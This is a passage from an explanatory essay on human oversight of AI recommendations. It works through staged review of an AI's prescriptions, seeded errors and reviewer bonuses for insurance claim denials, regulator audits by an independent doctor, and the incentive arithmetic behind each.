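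Reviewing every case makes most sense while nobody knows the error rate. But even if physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% (the upper 95% confidence limit). After 500 cases without an error, that limit falls to about 0.6%. Both figures assume that physicians catch every error, which the pilot could test by planting known errors. The staged approach also depends on the harm being mild or reversible, because after the first 100 patients a wrong prescription can take effect before a physician sees it. A drug that could cause a fatal reaction would need a much longer first stage.

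In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Laux (2024) assumes that reviewers may be incompetent or have harmful incentives. Democracies protect themselves against bad officeholders by limiting their terms and powers, making them give reasons and letting courts review what they do. Laux proposes similar principles for people who oversee AI, including collective decisions and transparency. An insurer could apply these principles by rotating reviewers, requiring a written reason for each denial and sending disputed claims to a panel.

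Some of these safeguards could weaken one another. Two people who share a decision may each rely on the other to check, as people did in the inspection experiments. The insurer could reduce this problem by having them decide separately before they compare answers, but it would have to pay both to read the file.

### A different day for the claims reviewer

The claims reviewer has 400 minutes a day, enough to read twenty files properly. Suppose the AI recommends denying 15 of her 100 claims and paying the other 85, and that one denial and two payments are wrong. The insurer could have her read all 15 denials, one seeded denial and four randomly chosen payments. The other payments would go through without her approval.

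Wrong payments mostly hurt the insurer, so it can decide how many to look for. Reading all 85 recommended payments would take the reviewer about 28 hours. If each wrong payment costs $500 and she finds 80% of them, the insurer would save $800, or less than $29 per hour of her time. It may reasonably prefer to improve the AI or check only the largest payments.

The insurer has no such reason to look for wrong denials. In 20 working days, a reviewer who reads the denials and catches 80% of the errors would prevent 16 wrong denials. The insurer would then have to pay claimants $8,000 and pay her about $800 in bonuses, at $50 for each seeded error she catches. It therefore has no reason to introduce seeded errors, even though they would give her a reason to check.

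A regulator could supply that reason by having an independent doctor re-read a random sample of denials without seeing the AI's recommendations. If the insurer has 50 such reviewers, 300 files a month would take the doctor 100 hours. The doctor would find about 20 wrong denials in the sample if the reviewers approved everything, but only about four if they caught 80% of the errors. The regulator could use the sample to estimate the total number of wrong denials and charge the insurer $600 for each, including those nobody found.

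Without checking, the insurer would pay $12,000 a month in charges for each reviewer's 20 wrong denials. With checking, it would pay $8,000 in valid claims, $2,400 in charges for the four remaining errors and $800 in bonuses, a total of $11,200, so checking would now save it money. The independent doctor should also examine denials that the reviewer changed to payments, to catch needless overrides.

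The developer and the claimants would still help correct errors. If the sample revealed a fault that affected many claims, the insurer could require the developer to fix it and recover some of its charges under their contract. Each denied claimant would receive the reasons and an easy way to appeal, and the insurer could use the mistakes found in successful appeals as new seeded errors.

The arrangement depends on the reviewer continuing to have twenty minutes for each file. If the AI began recommending 30 denials a day, reading those files would take ten hours, and the insurer would have to hire another reviewer or stop using the AI for some of those claims.
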